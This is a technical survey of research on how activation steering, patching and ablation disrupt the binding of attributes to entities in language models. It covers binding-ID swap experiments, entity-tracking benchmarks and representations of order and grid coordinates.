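# How activation interventions disrupt the binding of attributes to entities in language models

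## What binding is, and what it means to add a vector to a model's activations

Binding is a language model's internal record of which attribute in a text belongs to which entity. An entity is a thing the text describes, such as a person or a box, and an attribute is something the text says about it. Suppose a model reads "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." and is then asked "Where does Bob live?" If it had kept the names and countries but not their pairing, it could only guess, because the same words also fit a text in which Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France.

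Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call this the binding problem. Psychologists use the same name for the problem of how people see a colour as belonging to one object and not to the object next to it.

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal activations while it runs. The model's record of who lives where also consists of activations, so steering could plausibly damage it. No published study appears to have tested this directly by adding ordinary steering vectors and counting how often the model then assigns one entity's attribute to another. Some related experiments add vectors designed to target the binding mechanism, and others add vectors for unrelated purposes and record other kinds of damage.

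### How information gets from one word to another

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each next token from the ones before it. Almost all of them are transformers, stacks of layers with one vector for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe that vector as a running sum. It starts as an embedding, the numbers that stand for the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. They call the sum the residual stream. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, one layer makes two additions:

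x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Because the stream is a sum, information stays in it until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention component often works with only 64 or 128. Elhage and colleagues point out that this leaves room for different kinds of information to occupy different directions without interfering. A vector added from outside also stays in the sum and reaches all later layers, unless one of them cancels it. The harm it does to any one kind of information should depend on how far it points along the directions that carry that information.

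Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at every position. The head compares the query at the current token only with the keys at that token and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the current token's stream. The feed-forward part of the layer then processes each position separately.

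When the model reaches the end of the question about Bob, some attention head has to give "Thailand" a larger weight than "France". The word "Thailand" by itself has nothing to do with Bob, so the residual stream at that word must also contain something that ties it to him. Presumably an earlier layer put it there while the model was processing the passage. Feng and Steinhardt argue that it is an abstract tag, called a binding ID, which an entity shares with its attribute. Word order could help too, though Zhang and colleagues note that most current models apply positional information to the queries and keys inside attention and do not add it to the residual stream.

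### Context and memory

A model can also answer from facts stored in its weights, which are fixed after training. Given "The Colosseum is in", it continues with "Rome" even though no passage in the prompt says so. Researchers often describe the feed-forward layers as a memory for such facts, in which one set of weights detects a pattern and another writes the matching knowledge into the stream. Bob's move to Thailand cannot be in the weights, because someone made it up for the example. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that binding in context has to happen in the activations, which the model computes afresh for each text.

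In their experiments, the passage describes Bob as living in the capital city of Thailand, and the question is which city he lives in. The model must use the passage to link Bob to Thailand, and its weights to link Thailand to Bangkok. If it answers "Paris", the first step has probably gone wrong. If it answers "Chiang Mai", the error is more likely in the second step, which doesn't involve binding.

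Binding is also hard to measure because a model can answer correctly using patterns memorized in training. Eggs in recipes often end up in a bowl, so a model that says the eggs are in the bowl may have learned that pattern without following the recipe it was given. Kim and Schuster (2023) designed their test in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* to address this problem.

### The boxes task

Entity tracking requires a model to bind attributes to entities, update them as the text describes changes, and report the final state. Before 2023, the most relevant evidence that language models could do this came from Belinda Li and colleagues. In 2021, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. The model read descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour and drain, and the probe got the contents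 right for 75–76% of the entities it covered.

Kim and Schuster reanalyzed the beaker results and found that 62.7% of the beaker states had not changed from the start. In about another quarter, the beaker had been emptied, which can be inferred from a single word like "drain". Only 12.4% of the cases required following the text, and the probe was right on 3.1% of those.

The new test describes seven boxes, each holding up to three objects drawn from 100 everyday nouns. Twelve random operations then put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. At the start and after each operation, the model must complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains" for every box, which makes 91 questions per scenario. An answer counts only if it names all the objects in the box and no others. Associations learned in training don't help, because nothing about a brain or a bell suggests which numbered box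 it belongs in. The random baseline is fairly strong because it picks only from objects that have appeared in the same clause as the box in question.

GPT-3 and the smaller Flan-T5 models mostly repeated each box's initial contents, regardless of later changes. Only a GPT-3.5 model consistently beat the baseline in the main comparison, and after seven changes to a box it still named the full contents in more than a quarter of cases. Kim and Schuster suspected that training on computer code made the difference, since code requires a model to keep track of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested this on pairs of open models with and without extra code training. The code-trained model generally did better, by a lot in some model families and barely in others. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent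 benefit.

In the 2024 paper, Llama 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 97.93% on boxes that no operation had touched and 4.34% on boxes that at least one had. The untouched boxes test binding alone, as in the Alice and Bob example but with seven names instead of two. The model could look up what a box held but failed to update the contents after an operation.

Those results are old, and the format may have made models look worse than they are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) replaced the boxes with short, readable stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. Human participants, working under a time limit, got 75.3% right when they had to recall the place and 79.3% when they chose between options. A model with 410 million parameters reached the human level, at least when scored by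 which ending it assigned the higher probability. Models of about 70 billion parameters were close to perfect at every level of complexity. Invented words and absurd objects made little difference, which is evidence against memorization as the explanation. Since a capable model makes almost no mistakes on simple passages without steering, mistakes that appear when somebody adds a vector should be easy to see.

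### Reading activations and changing them

Finding information in a network with a probe does not settle what one can conclude from it, because the model may never use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises this well-known weakness in its history of the field. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a clear example. Their probes could detect an object's removal from its box using the activations at either the object's name or the box's number. Erasing the signal at the box's number did not change the model's answers about the removed object, but erasing it at the object's name, in the earlier layers, did.

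To find out what a model uses, one has to intervene. The standard tool is activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of the model with activations from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the recipe roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite some chosen activations with the saved ones.
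3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers, tokens or components.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so any shift in the answer must come from activations that depend on the landmark. The experimenter can patch the whole residual stream at one layer and one token, a single attention head, or something smaller. Copying activations from a run that works into one that does not shows which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying the other way shows which are necessary for it. Feng and Steinhardt patch more broadly than most, replacing all activations at one entity or attribute across every layer. They hold the later entities and attributes in the passage fixed so that the change cannot spread through them.

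Steering adds where patching replaces. If h is the residual stream at some layer and token, the steered version is

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is a number the experimenter picks. A negative α pushes the other way.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made v from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted. With that vector added, the prompt "I hate you because" continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". One pair makes for a noisy vector, however, because the two prompts differ in more than the thing one cares about. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds. Each of their pairs consists of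 one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one letter showing the behaviour (sycophancy, say, or refusal) and one showing its opposite. The steering vector is a difference of means:

v = (mean activation over the prompts that show the behaviour) − (mean activation over the prompts that show its opposite)

Whatever the two sets share cancels out, which should leave the behaviour. This is still the usual method, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) starts from the same formula.

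Most of these methods add the vector at a single layer, which researchers choose by trial and error. Turner and colleagues found the middle layers most effective. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on held-out questions and chose layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

There is less agreement about tokens. Turner and colleagues add the vector at chosen positions in the prompt, and Panickssery and colleagues at every position after the prompt. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) it goes in at all positions, prompt and answer alike, and in the main experiment of *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) only at the position just before the answer. For binding this choice ought to matter, and one can see why from the architecture alone. Attention looks only backwards. A vector that enters after the prompt cannot touch the residual stream at "Bob"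 or "Thailand", so it leaves the stored record as it was and can only disturb the lookup. A vector that enters at every prompt token can disturb both. (This is a deduction, and no experiment on ordinary steering vectors seems to have tested it.)

Patching and steering also differ in the size of the change they make. A patched activation is one the model produced on some text, while a steered one may resemble nothing the model ever produces. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vectors were much longer than the model's natural changes in activation, and their length strongly affected the results. The paper measures effects on a scale where 1 means the intervention did as much as patching in the target activations at all later layers. In one of the two models, the vector made for the task scored 0.544, while a vector made for a different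 task, rescaled to the same length, scored 0.665. Testing only the first vector would have wrongly suggested that the effect depended on its direction. This is why the usual control is a matched-norm random vector, which has the same length as the tested vector but points in a random direction.

The last intervention removes a direction. If r is a vector of length one, the edited activation is

h' = h − (h·r)r

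The term h·r measures how much of h lies along r, and the subtraction sets that amount to zero, so there is no strength to choose. Tang and colleagues used a version of this to erase their removal signal, at one token and one layer at a time. This is not necessarily gentler than adding a vector. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that the edited activation may not correspond to anything meaningful, and that some models then produce nonsense.

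### Four ways for an answer to go wrong

When an intervention makes a model worse at answering questions about a passage, the size of the drop is of limited interest until we know what the model answers instead. No model has a stored fact about where Alice and Bob live, so this example uses landmarks in a short piece of fiction: "The Eiffel Tower stands in Bangkok. The Colosseum stands in Lima." The model is asked where the Colosseum stands in the story.

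| Answer | Kind of answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lima | correct | the passage, right entity |
| Bangkok | swap error | the passage, wrong entity |
| Rome | remembered fact | the weights |
| Oslo | fabrication | neither the passage nor the stored fact |
| "stands the the in stands" | incoherent text | no answer to classify |

Only "Bangkok" points to a binding error in particular. The model has evidently retained the cities in the passage and produced the right kind of answer, but attached the wrong city to the entity. The error rate helps show whether the pairing was lost or reversed. With two entities, a model that has lost the pairing and guesses between the two cities will be wrong half the time. If it is wrong nearly every time, the pairing has survived but has been reversed.

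A model can answer "Rome" even when its record of the passage is intact, if a fact stored in training overrides that record. This error looks like a fabrication because Rome doesn't appear in the passage. The two can be told apart by asking the question without the passage and checking whether the model still answers "Rome". The passage also must not place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, because a swap error would then give the same answer as the remembered fact.

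Fabrications can have causes other than lost information. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector produced wedding words in more than 90% of completions when added at the best layer. A vector with such a strong effect may add words from its topic to the answer, regardless of what the model has recorded about the Colosseum. Panickssery and colleagues found that large steering strengths made their models' writing worse, so they limited the strengths. A model steered into incoherence will fail any test, including a binding test.

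Accuracy alone does not distinguish these errors. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this without steering, in models that answer questions about photographs. Each photograph shows three to six things of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and the questions are about the colour or position of one of them. Two commercial models had similar accuracy, 81.52% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and 80.13% for Gemini-3.5-Flash. But Qwen gave the colour or position of another item in the photograph on 9.31% of all questions, compared with 5.79% for Gemini. These swaps made up half of Qwen's mistakes and less than a third of Gemini's. Gemini more often gave an answer that matched none of the items.

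The checks used with early steering methods would have missed a swap. Turner and colleagues tested for side effects with a set of general-knowledge sentences, and Panickssery and colleagues used ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Both found little damage. But these checks rely mainly on what the model learned in training, so a model could pass either one and still wrongly say that Bob lives in France.

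## The binding ID experiments, in which an added vector swaps two people's attributes

Feng and Steinhardt added vectors to the activations of open models from 2023, the LLaMA and Pythia families, and made them answer that Bob lives in Paris even though the unchanged passage put him in Thailand. They wanted to learn how a model records which attribute belongs to which person, rather than to steer it, so they designed the vectors to alter only that record. Their results therefore show what an added vector can do when it is meant to alter binding, but not how often an ordinary steering vector does the same by accident.

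Most of the experiments use two-sentence passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A question follows the passage, and the prompt ends with "Bob lives in the city of", so the next token should be the answer. Each name and country is a single token, which makes its activations easy to find. The main model is LLaMA-30b.

### The hypothesis

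Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model does the following.

1. It gives each pair an abstract tag, the binding ID, which does not depend on the particular name or country. The first pair gets ID 0 and the second gets ID 1.
2. At each name, its activations hold the name and the ID: Alice with 0, Bob with 1.
3. At each country, its activations hold the country and the ID: France with 0, Thailand with 1.
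4. To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's.

The bold part of the claim is that these activations hold nothing else that affects the answer. If this is right, the model can answer questions about Alice without keeping any trace of "Alice" at the word "France". Feng and Steinhardt had to rule out a simpler design, which they call direct binding. When the model processes "France", its attention can already reach "Alice", so it could copy the name into the activations at that word.

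They also found that the token right after a name carries some of the name's binding information, so whenever they changed a name's activations, they changed that token's activations too.

### Two predictions, tested by patching

If the hypothesis is right, copying a country's activations from one passage into another should bind that country to whoever has the matching ID in the new passage. The paper calls this factorizability. Suppose a second passage says that Carol lives in the capital of Japan and Dan in the capital of Italy, and the activations at "Japan" are copied over those at "France" in the first passage. Under direct binding, the copied activations would still refer to Carol, so no country would be linked to Alice. Under binding IDs, they would represent Japan with ID 0, which is also Alice's ID, so the model should answer "Tokyo" when asked about Alice.

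The models behaved as the binding ID account predicts. After the patch, they gave the new city a high probability when asked about the first person and still gave the old answer when asked about the second. When Feng and Steinhardt copied the name along with the country, the models answered a question about the new person with the new city. When asked about the person whose activations had been overwritten, the models gave all the cities roughly equal probabilities, as expected if no tag was left to match.

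The model could also show factorizability if it pairs names and countries by their positions in the text, since each of these patches put the new country in the old one's place. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt relied on the fact that LLaMA and Pythia, like most current models, apply position only inside attention, through rotary position embeddings. An experimenter can therefore change the position that attention assigns to an activation without changing the activation itself.

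Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names in small steps until they had swapped positions, then did the same with the two countries. A model that paired names with countries by position would have reversed its answers by the end. Moving the names changed almost nothing, while moving the countries shifted the probabilities slightly. This shift did not depend on the pairing, because a country moved later in the text gained probability whichever person the question was about. They attribute the shift to rotary embeddings, which tend to weaken attention to distant tokens.

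They argue informally that factorizability and position independence together leave binding IDs as the only possible mechanism. The argument seems right to rule out token positions, but it does not settle what a binding ID represents. ID 0 always goes to the first pair and ID 1 to the second, so the IDs could just as well record the order of the pairs. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) argues that the activations do contain such a record.

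### From averages to a difference vector

Patching replaces everything at a token, the country as well as its tag. To change the tag alone, one needs to know how the model combines the two. Feng and Steinhardt guessed that it simply adds them:

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Here Γ_A(a, k) is the activations at attribute a in pair k. The term f_A(a) represents the attribute itself (France, say), and b_A(k) is the binding ID vector. Entities have their own binding vectors, so each binding ID consists of two vectors, one for the name and one for the country.

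Nobody can observe f or b separately, because only their sum appears in the model. But suppose that Thailand stands in the second pair of one passage and in the first pair of another. Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes Thailand:

Γ_A(Thailand, 1) − Γ_A(Thailand, 0)

= [f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)] − [f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)]

= b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Adding the difference vector Δ_A(1) turns ID 0 into ID 1. A single subtraction would give a noisy estimate of this vector, so Feng and Steinhardt took the mean activations at the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the mean activations at the first. Any country is as likely to come second as first, so the countries cancel and the difference between the IDs remains. The same procedure on the names gives Δ_E(1).

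This is the same difference of means that Panickssery and colleagues used for steering, but their two sets differed in a behaviour, while these differ in whether the word belongs to the first or second pair.

### Swapping Alice's and Bob's countries

To swap the tags on the two countries, add the difference vector at "France" and subtract it at "Thailand":

France: f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(France) + b_A(1)

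Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) − Δ_A(1) = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

Swapping the countries' IDs leaves Bob and France both with ID 1. Asked about Bob, the model should then retrieve France and answer "Paris". Asked about Alice, it should answer "Bangkok". Swapping the names' IDs instead should have the same effect. Swapping both should restore the correct answers, because each person again shares an ID with the correct country, though not the ID they started with.

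| | No change | Countries' IDs swapped | Names' IDs swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thailand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted city for Bob | Bangkok | Paris | Paris | Bangkok |

The measured accuracies, which count an answer as correct if it fits the original passage, were very close to this prediction. For comparison, Feng and Steinhardt repeated each intervention with random vectors of the same length.

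| Question about | Vectors used | No change | Countries | Names | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | binding ID difference | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | binding ID difference | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| First person | random | | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second person | random | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero, far below the 50% expected from guessing, means that the vectors reversed the pairing. The column for both swaps is the most convincing evidence. The second swap undid the effect of the first, whereas it should have done further harm if the vectors worked by damaging the model.

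The random vectors show that the size of the change was harmless by itself. They are weaker evidence about steering vectors that carry a meaning, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to the small set of binding directions.

Feng and Steinhardt compared only the probabilities of the two cities that fit the passage. If the model's most probable answer had been "Oslo", the score would not have registered it, so the experiment could not detect fabrications. They also corrected for the model's bias toward later countries. For each of the two positions in the passage, they took the median log-probability of its city over all questions and subtracted it before comparing the two cities. This fairly tests whether the binding information is present, since the correction uses no knowledge of the right answers. But it means that an accuracy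 of 0.00 doesn't measure how often the model would have written "Paris".

This procedure also differs greatly from ordinary steering. The difference vector has a separate part for every layer, whereas most steering methods use one layer. The procedure adds the vector at one chosen word and subtracts it at another, and it freezes the activations at later names and countries, as in the patching experiments.

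The swap also changed the model's answers when it had to reason further from the swapped attributes. In a harder version of the task, the question itself gives the favourite colour of the person living in Paris (tan), the person living in Edinburgh (rust) and so on, then asks which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to connect Elizabeth to France, France to Paris and Paris to tan. Feng and Steinhardt gave this task to LLaMA-65b, which scored 0.73 on questions about the first person and 0.79 on questions about the second. With one set of tags swapped, the scores fell to between 0.24 and 0.28, and with both sets swapped they recovered to 0.71 and 0.77. Since the score compares two colours, a perfect swap followed by equally unreliable reasoning would give 0.27 and 0.21, close to the observed figures. So the model seems to reason about as well from the false pairing as from the true one,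 which would make such an error hard to notice from the quality of the answer.

Passages that tie three things together gave even cleaner results. In one, Carol from Italy likes arts and Samuel from Italy likes swimming. Feng and Steinhardt tried all six ways of holding one of the three categories fixed, asking about another and having the model supply the third. Accuracy was 1.00 without intervention, at most 0.03 after a single swap and at least 0.99 after both swaps. Capitals may be slightly harder because the model must also remember which city is the capital of which country.

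### How far apart two tags must be

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether a binding ID must be one of a few fixed codes, with everything in between meaningless, by trying IDs that the model had never produced itself. They used LLaMA-13b, a smaller model, to save computation.

The first intervention gave both pairs ID 0 by subtracting Δ_E(1) from the second name and Δ_A(1) from the second country. Accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. The information about Bob and Thailand was still there, but the model couldn't tell which name belonged with which country because both pairs had the same ID.

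Then they added new tags. From passages with three pairs they obtained two difference vectors, Δ(1) and Δ(2), and mixed them in varying amounts:

new tag offset = ηΔ(1) + νΔ(2)

The researchers held one pair's binding ID fixed and varied the other pair's across a grid of values for η and ν. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two IDs were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart, even for mixtures with negative coefficients, which lie well outside the region between the three IDs the model uses naturally. Binding IDs therefore behave like points in a continuous space, the binding subspace, where two IDs work if they are far enough apart.

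Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the tags, since attention scores are a kind of similarity measure between vectors. This fits the pattern, because such a head would give similar weights to two similar tags, leaving the model little basis for choosing between them.

An added vector can cause errors in two ways. It can push the tags together, so that the model answers at chance, or move each tag to where the other one was, which reverses the answers. Swapping the tags requires a much more specific change, because the vector must have the right direction and length and must be added at one word and subtracted at the other.

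### Other tasks, other models and longer lists

To test whether the vectors work beyond people and capitals, Feng and Steinhardt took difference vectors from several kinds of passage and tried them on the capitals task, this time with three people. They first erased the tags in the capitals passage by subtracting its own difference vectors, and then added the vectors from another task. If the added vectors work as tags, accuracy should recover.

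| Source of the vectors | Form of the passage | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | one person and country per sentence | 0.88 |
| Parallel | both names first, then both countries | 0.87 |
| Fruits | people and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Shapes | shapes and their colours | 0.71 |
| Biographies | people and one-sentence biographies | 0.47 |
| None added back | | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |

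Guessing among three cities gives 0.33, and the task's own vectors score 0.88, which is the best one can expect. A tag taken from sentences about coloured shapes thus achieved most of the possible gain over guessing in sentences about where people live. In the standard task, each name shares a sentence with its country, so the tag might mark only which sentence a word belongs to. The parallel version tests this possibility by putting all the names and countries in one sentence, joined by "respectively", and its vectors worked almost as well as the original ones. The weak result for biographies is expected because the attribute there is a whole sentence, with the information spread over many tokens.

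The same experiment gives a hint about fabrication, which accuracy does not measure. Feng and Steinhardt also report the average log-probability of the correct city, which converts to a typical probability of about 36% with the task's own vectors and 16% with the tags erased. If the other two cities that fit the passage are about as likely as the correct one once the pairing is gone, the three together still receive roughly half of the model's probability. This rough calculation leaves the other half unexplained, but it suggests that a model without usable tags mostly confuses the people in the passage rather than naming unrelated cities.

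To compare models, Feng and Steinhardt again used three pairs and shifted the tags in a circle, so that the first person should get the second's attribute, the second the third's, and the third the first's. The shift worked in every sufficiently large model they tried from the two families, and it worked better as the models grew. They take this as a sign that larger models represent binding in a more orderly way. It would also mean that attributes are easier to swap cleanly in larger models, given the right vector. Models that process images seem to have something similar. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes tags based on where an object is in the picture.

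None of these passages has more than three pairs, except for some of the examples with three linked terms. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) describe the small contexts as a limitation of the early work, and they found that retrieval by position becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. A clean swap between two people is therefore poor evidence of what the same kind of vector would do in a passage about twenty people.

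### A task without binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt found one task where the model binds directly. The prompt lists two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then gives a film review, and the model must reply with the letter that matches the review's sentiment. Because the options come first, the model has to link each letter to its word before it processes the review that determines the answer. LLaMA-30b could not do the task in this unusual order, so they used tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions.

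The second prompt swapped the letters, so that A stood for negative and C for positive. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from the end of each option line in this prompt into the same place in the original. Copying only the activations at the last token of the option word and the whitespace after it reversed the model's answers almost completely, even though this text is the same in both prompts.

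Binding IDs cannot explain this, because "Negative" comes first in both prompts. It would have the same tag in both, so copying it across should change nothing. The activations at the end of the line must therefore contain the letter itself. A vector that swaps binding IDs would presumably have no effect on such a task, but Feng and Steinhardt report only the patching. It is hard to say how common direct binding is, because this is one task in one model, and the main experiments use a different model.

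### Swapping the lookup instead of the record

In the experiments above, the vector is added at the names and countries, so it alters the model's representation of the passage. A later study altered only the question. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences of five arbitrary tokens: an entity, its attribute, a second entity, its attribute, and one of the two entities again as the question. A typical sequence would be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the correct next token is "tall".

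They averaged the activations at the question token over many sequences that ask about the first entity, and separately over many that ask about the second. To make the swap, they subtracted one average and added the other at the question token only. They computed the averages on half of the entities and tested on the other half, so the vectors could not depend on particular words. The model then gave the other entity's attribute 100% of the time. A swap counted only if the model's actual output was the other attribute, so this test could detect fabrications, which Feng and Steinhardt's scoring cannot.

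Adding a vector only after the passage leaves the record intact but can still send the lookup to the wrong entity every time, at least in these small models. This vector was also made for the purpose, and the models were trained only on this task.

The swap's success also depended on the training data. The success rate fell to 44% when each token in the data was always an entity or always an attribute, and it was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens. Models trained on such limited data probably solve the task partly in other ways. The architecture mattered less, since the swap also succeeded 100% of the time in a plain feed-forward network without attention.

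Results are less clear-cut in larger and newer models. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) adapted the difference vectors to four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their passages put one object in each of three boxes and then swap the contents of two boxes, so the model must apply the swap before it can answer. They changed only the queries and keys of a small group of attention heads that help select which box to look up, rather than the whole residual stream. Shifting the query should make these heads attend to a different tag, and shifting the keys should move the tags themselves.

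In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, shifting the query changed which tag got the most attention in 47% of cases, and shifting the keys did so in 31%, compared with 6% for a random vector of equal length. Shifting both at once changed the tag in only 12% of cases, which resembles the cancellation in Feng and Steinhardt's table. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, shifting the keys changed the tag in 36% of cases, while shifting the query changed it no more often than a random vector did. Shifting both still changed it in 27% of cases. In the larger Gemma model, shifting the query had almost no effect.

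These percentages don't contradict the nearly perfect swaps of 2023, because they measure changes in attention rather than wrong answers, and other heads could still work as before. But they suggest that models differ in where they store the tags that an added vector would have to alter. Oh and Demberg note that averaging recovers a tag only if the model represents it as a roughly fixed direction, and that otherwise their interventions would underestimate the mechanism.

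## Binding stored as order and as positions on a grid

Feng and Steinhardt's tags may simply record the order in which the pairs appear. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found a direction in the activations along which the pairs line up in order of appearance. They could make a model answer with the contents of the second box, the third, and so on up to the seventh by shifting the activations along this direction.

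### A direction for order

Each passage places seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and is followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". The researchers recorded the activations at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence across 1,000 prompts. They then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using labels. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations lined up along one of these directions in the order the boxes appeared in the passage, regardless of their letters. The other layers showed no clear pattern.

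To steer along this direction, let x₀ be the activation at the letter of a box that comes first in its passage, and x₃ the activation for one that comes fourth, since the count starts at zero. The matrix B gives an activation's coordinates along the two main directions, and Bᵀ turns coordinates back into a full-length vector. Then

s(0→3) = mean of Bx₃ − mean of Bx₀

x₀* = x₀ + α Bᵀ s(0→3)

This vector is also a difference of means, but it keeps only two directions out of thousands. The researchers added it at layer 8, at a single token, with α = 1.25. This raised the fourth object's score and its share of the model's answers. Vectors made for the other positions in the list had the corresponding effects. This edit is much closer to normal steering than Feng and Steinhardt's, because their vectors had a part for every layer and altered the passage.

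In a second version, the researchers skipped the averaging and pushed the first box along the order direction in steps of fixed size. One step should give the second object, two steps the third, and so on. These are the answers for two of their passages:

| Steps | Box Z: object at that place | Box Z: answer | Box Q: object at that place | Box Q: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone | boot | boot |
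| 2 | map | map | fan | fan |
| 3 | coat | map | crown | crown |
| 4 | string | string | guitar | guitar |
| 5 | watch | watch | bag | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat | watch | watch |

The paper prints answers for 18 passages, some about boxes and others about people who sell, move or bring things. Of the 108 answers, 88 name the object that the number of steps predicts, and the other 20 are off by one place. All 108 are swap errors rather than fabrications, because each names an object that the passage assigns to a different entity. The printed examples may be cleaner than the average case. The researchers explain the misses by saying that each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a fixed step can stop short of the next range or jump over it.

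The direction might still encode a word's token position in the text rather than its rank among the pairs. To check, the researchers put filler phrases of different lengths before the passage, which changes every token position but keeps the order the same. The coordinate along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length. They also inserted "ah, ah" after the first pair, so that an interjection occupied the second pair's old position. Shifting the first box's activation one step along the direction still made the model output the second object.

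In another control, the researchers rewrote the passages so that the objects and boxes were just lying around, without saying which object was in which box. The order of the objects and boxes remained almost as easy to find. The direction therefore encodes order even when there is nothing to bind, and binding seems to use information that the model represents anyway.

An edit at one token in the question is enough because nearly everything the model needs to find the right pair passes through the entity in the question and the token after it. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the model's final token from attending to the entity, in layers 11 to 16 only, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. It fell to 6% when they also blocked attention to the token after the entity.

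Edits along the order direction had similar effects in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a version of Llama with extra training that tracks entities better. The effect was about twice as strong in Float-7B as in Llama2-7B. The researchers suggest that the extra training strengthened the order record, but they also used a multiplier of 5 for Float-7B and 3 for Llama2-7B, which may explain part of the difference.

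### Two coordinates in place of one

A single number is enough when a passage gives one fact about each entity, but most texts give several. If a passage names the country where a table is made and the country where it is designed, the model has to track which product each country goes with and whether the product is made or designed there. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose that the model does this with a grid, in which two coordinates identify the cell for each attribute. The entity index records which entity the attribute belongs to, numbered by order of introduction, and the relation index records the kind of fact.

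Each test passage describes three entities with four facts about each, which makes twelve cells. The passages cover five domains, such as products and countries or people and jobs, with 1,000 passages per domain. GPT-4o-mini turned a list of facts into a short story for each passage, so the wording varies.

The researchers recorded activations at the attributes in the passage and labelled each one with its two indices. They then fitted a partial least squares regression, which looks for the directions in the activations that vary most closely with the labels. Using the labels helps it find a signal that accounts for little of the overall variation, which principal component analysis can miss. The regression produces a matrix W that converts an activation into a few coordinates.

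In Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five components predicted both indices almost perfectly. The fit was best around layer 15 of 32 and weaker in early and late layers. Plotted on the first two coordinates, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities separated along one direction and relations along another.

The relation index is not simply a count of facts within a sentence. The shuffled passages kept the first entity's facts in order but rearranged those of the other two entities. A matrix fitted to the original passages still predicted the indices in the shuffled ones, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). The fit also held when other entities came between two facts about the same entity, and in 13 further arrangements that omitted some facts, where R² was about 0.95.

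The evidence that the relation coordinate tracks order is weaker than the evidence for the entity coordinate. In the sample passages, every story in a domain introduces its relations in the same order, so "manufactured in" always comes first and "banned in" always comes fourth. A matrix that captured only the relations' meanings would therefore score just as well. Dai and colleagues found that relations with similar meanings, such as working as something and serving as something, do get similar coordinates, so the relation coordinate probably reflects both order and meaning.

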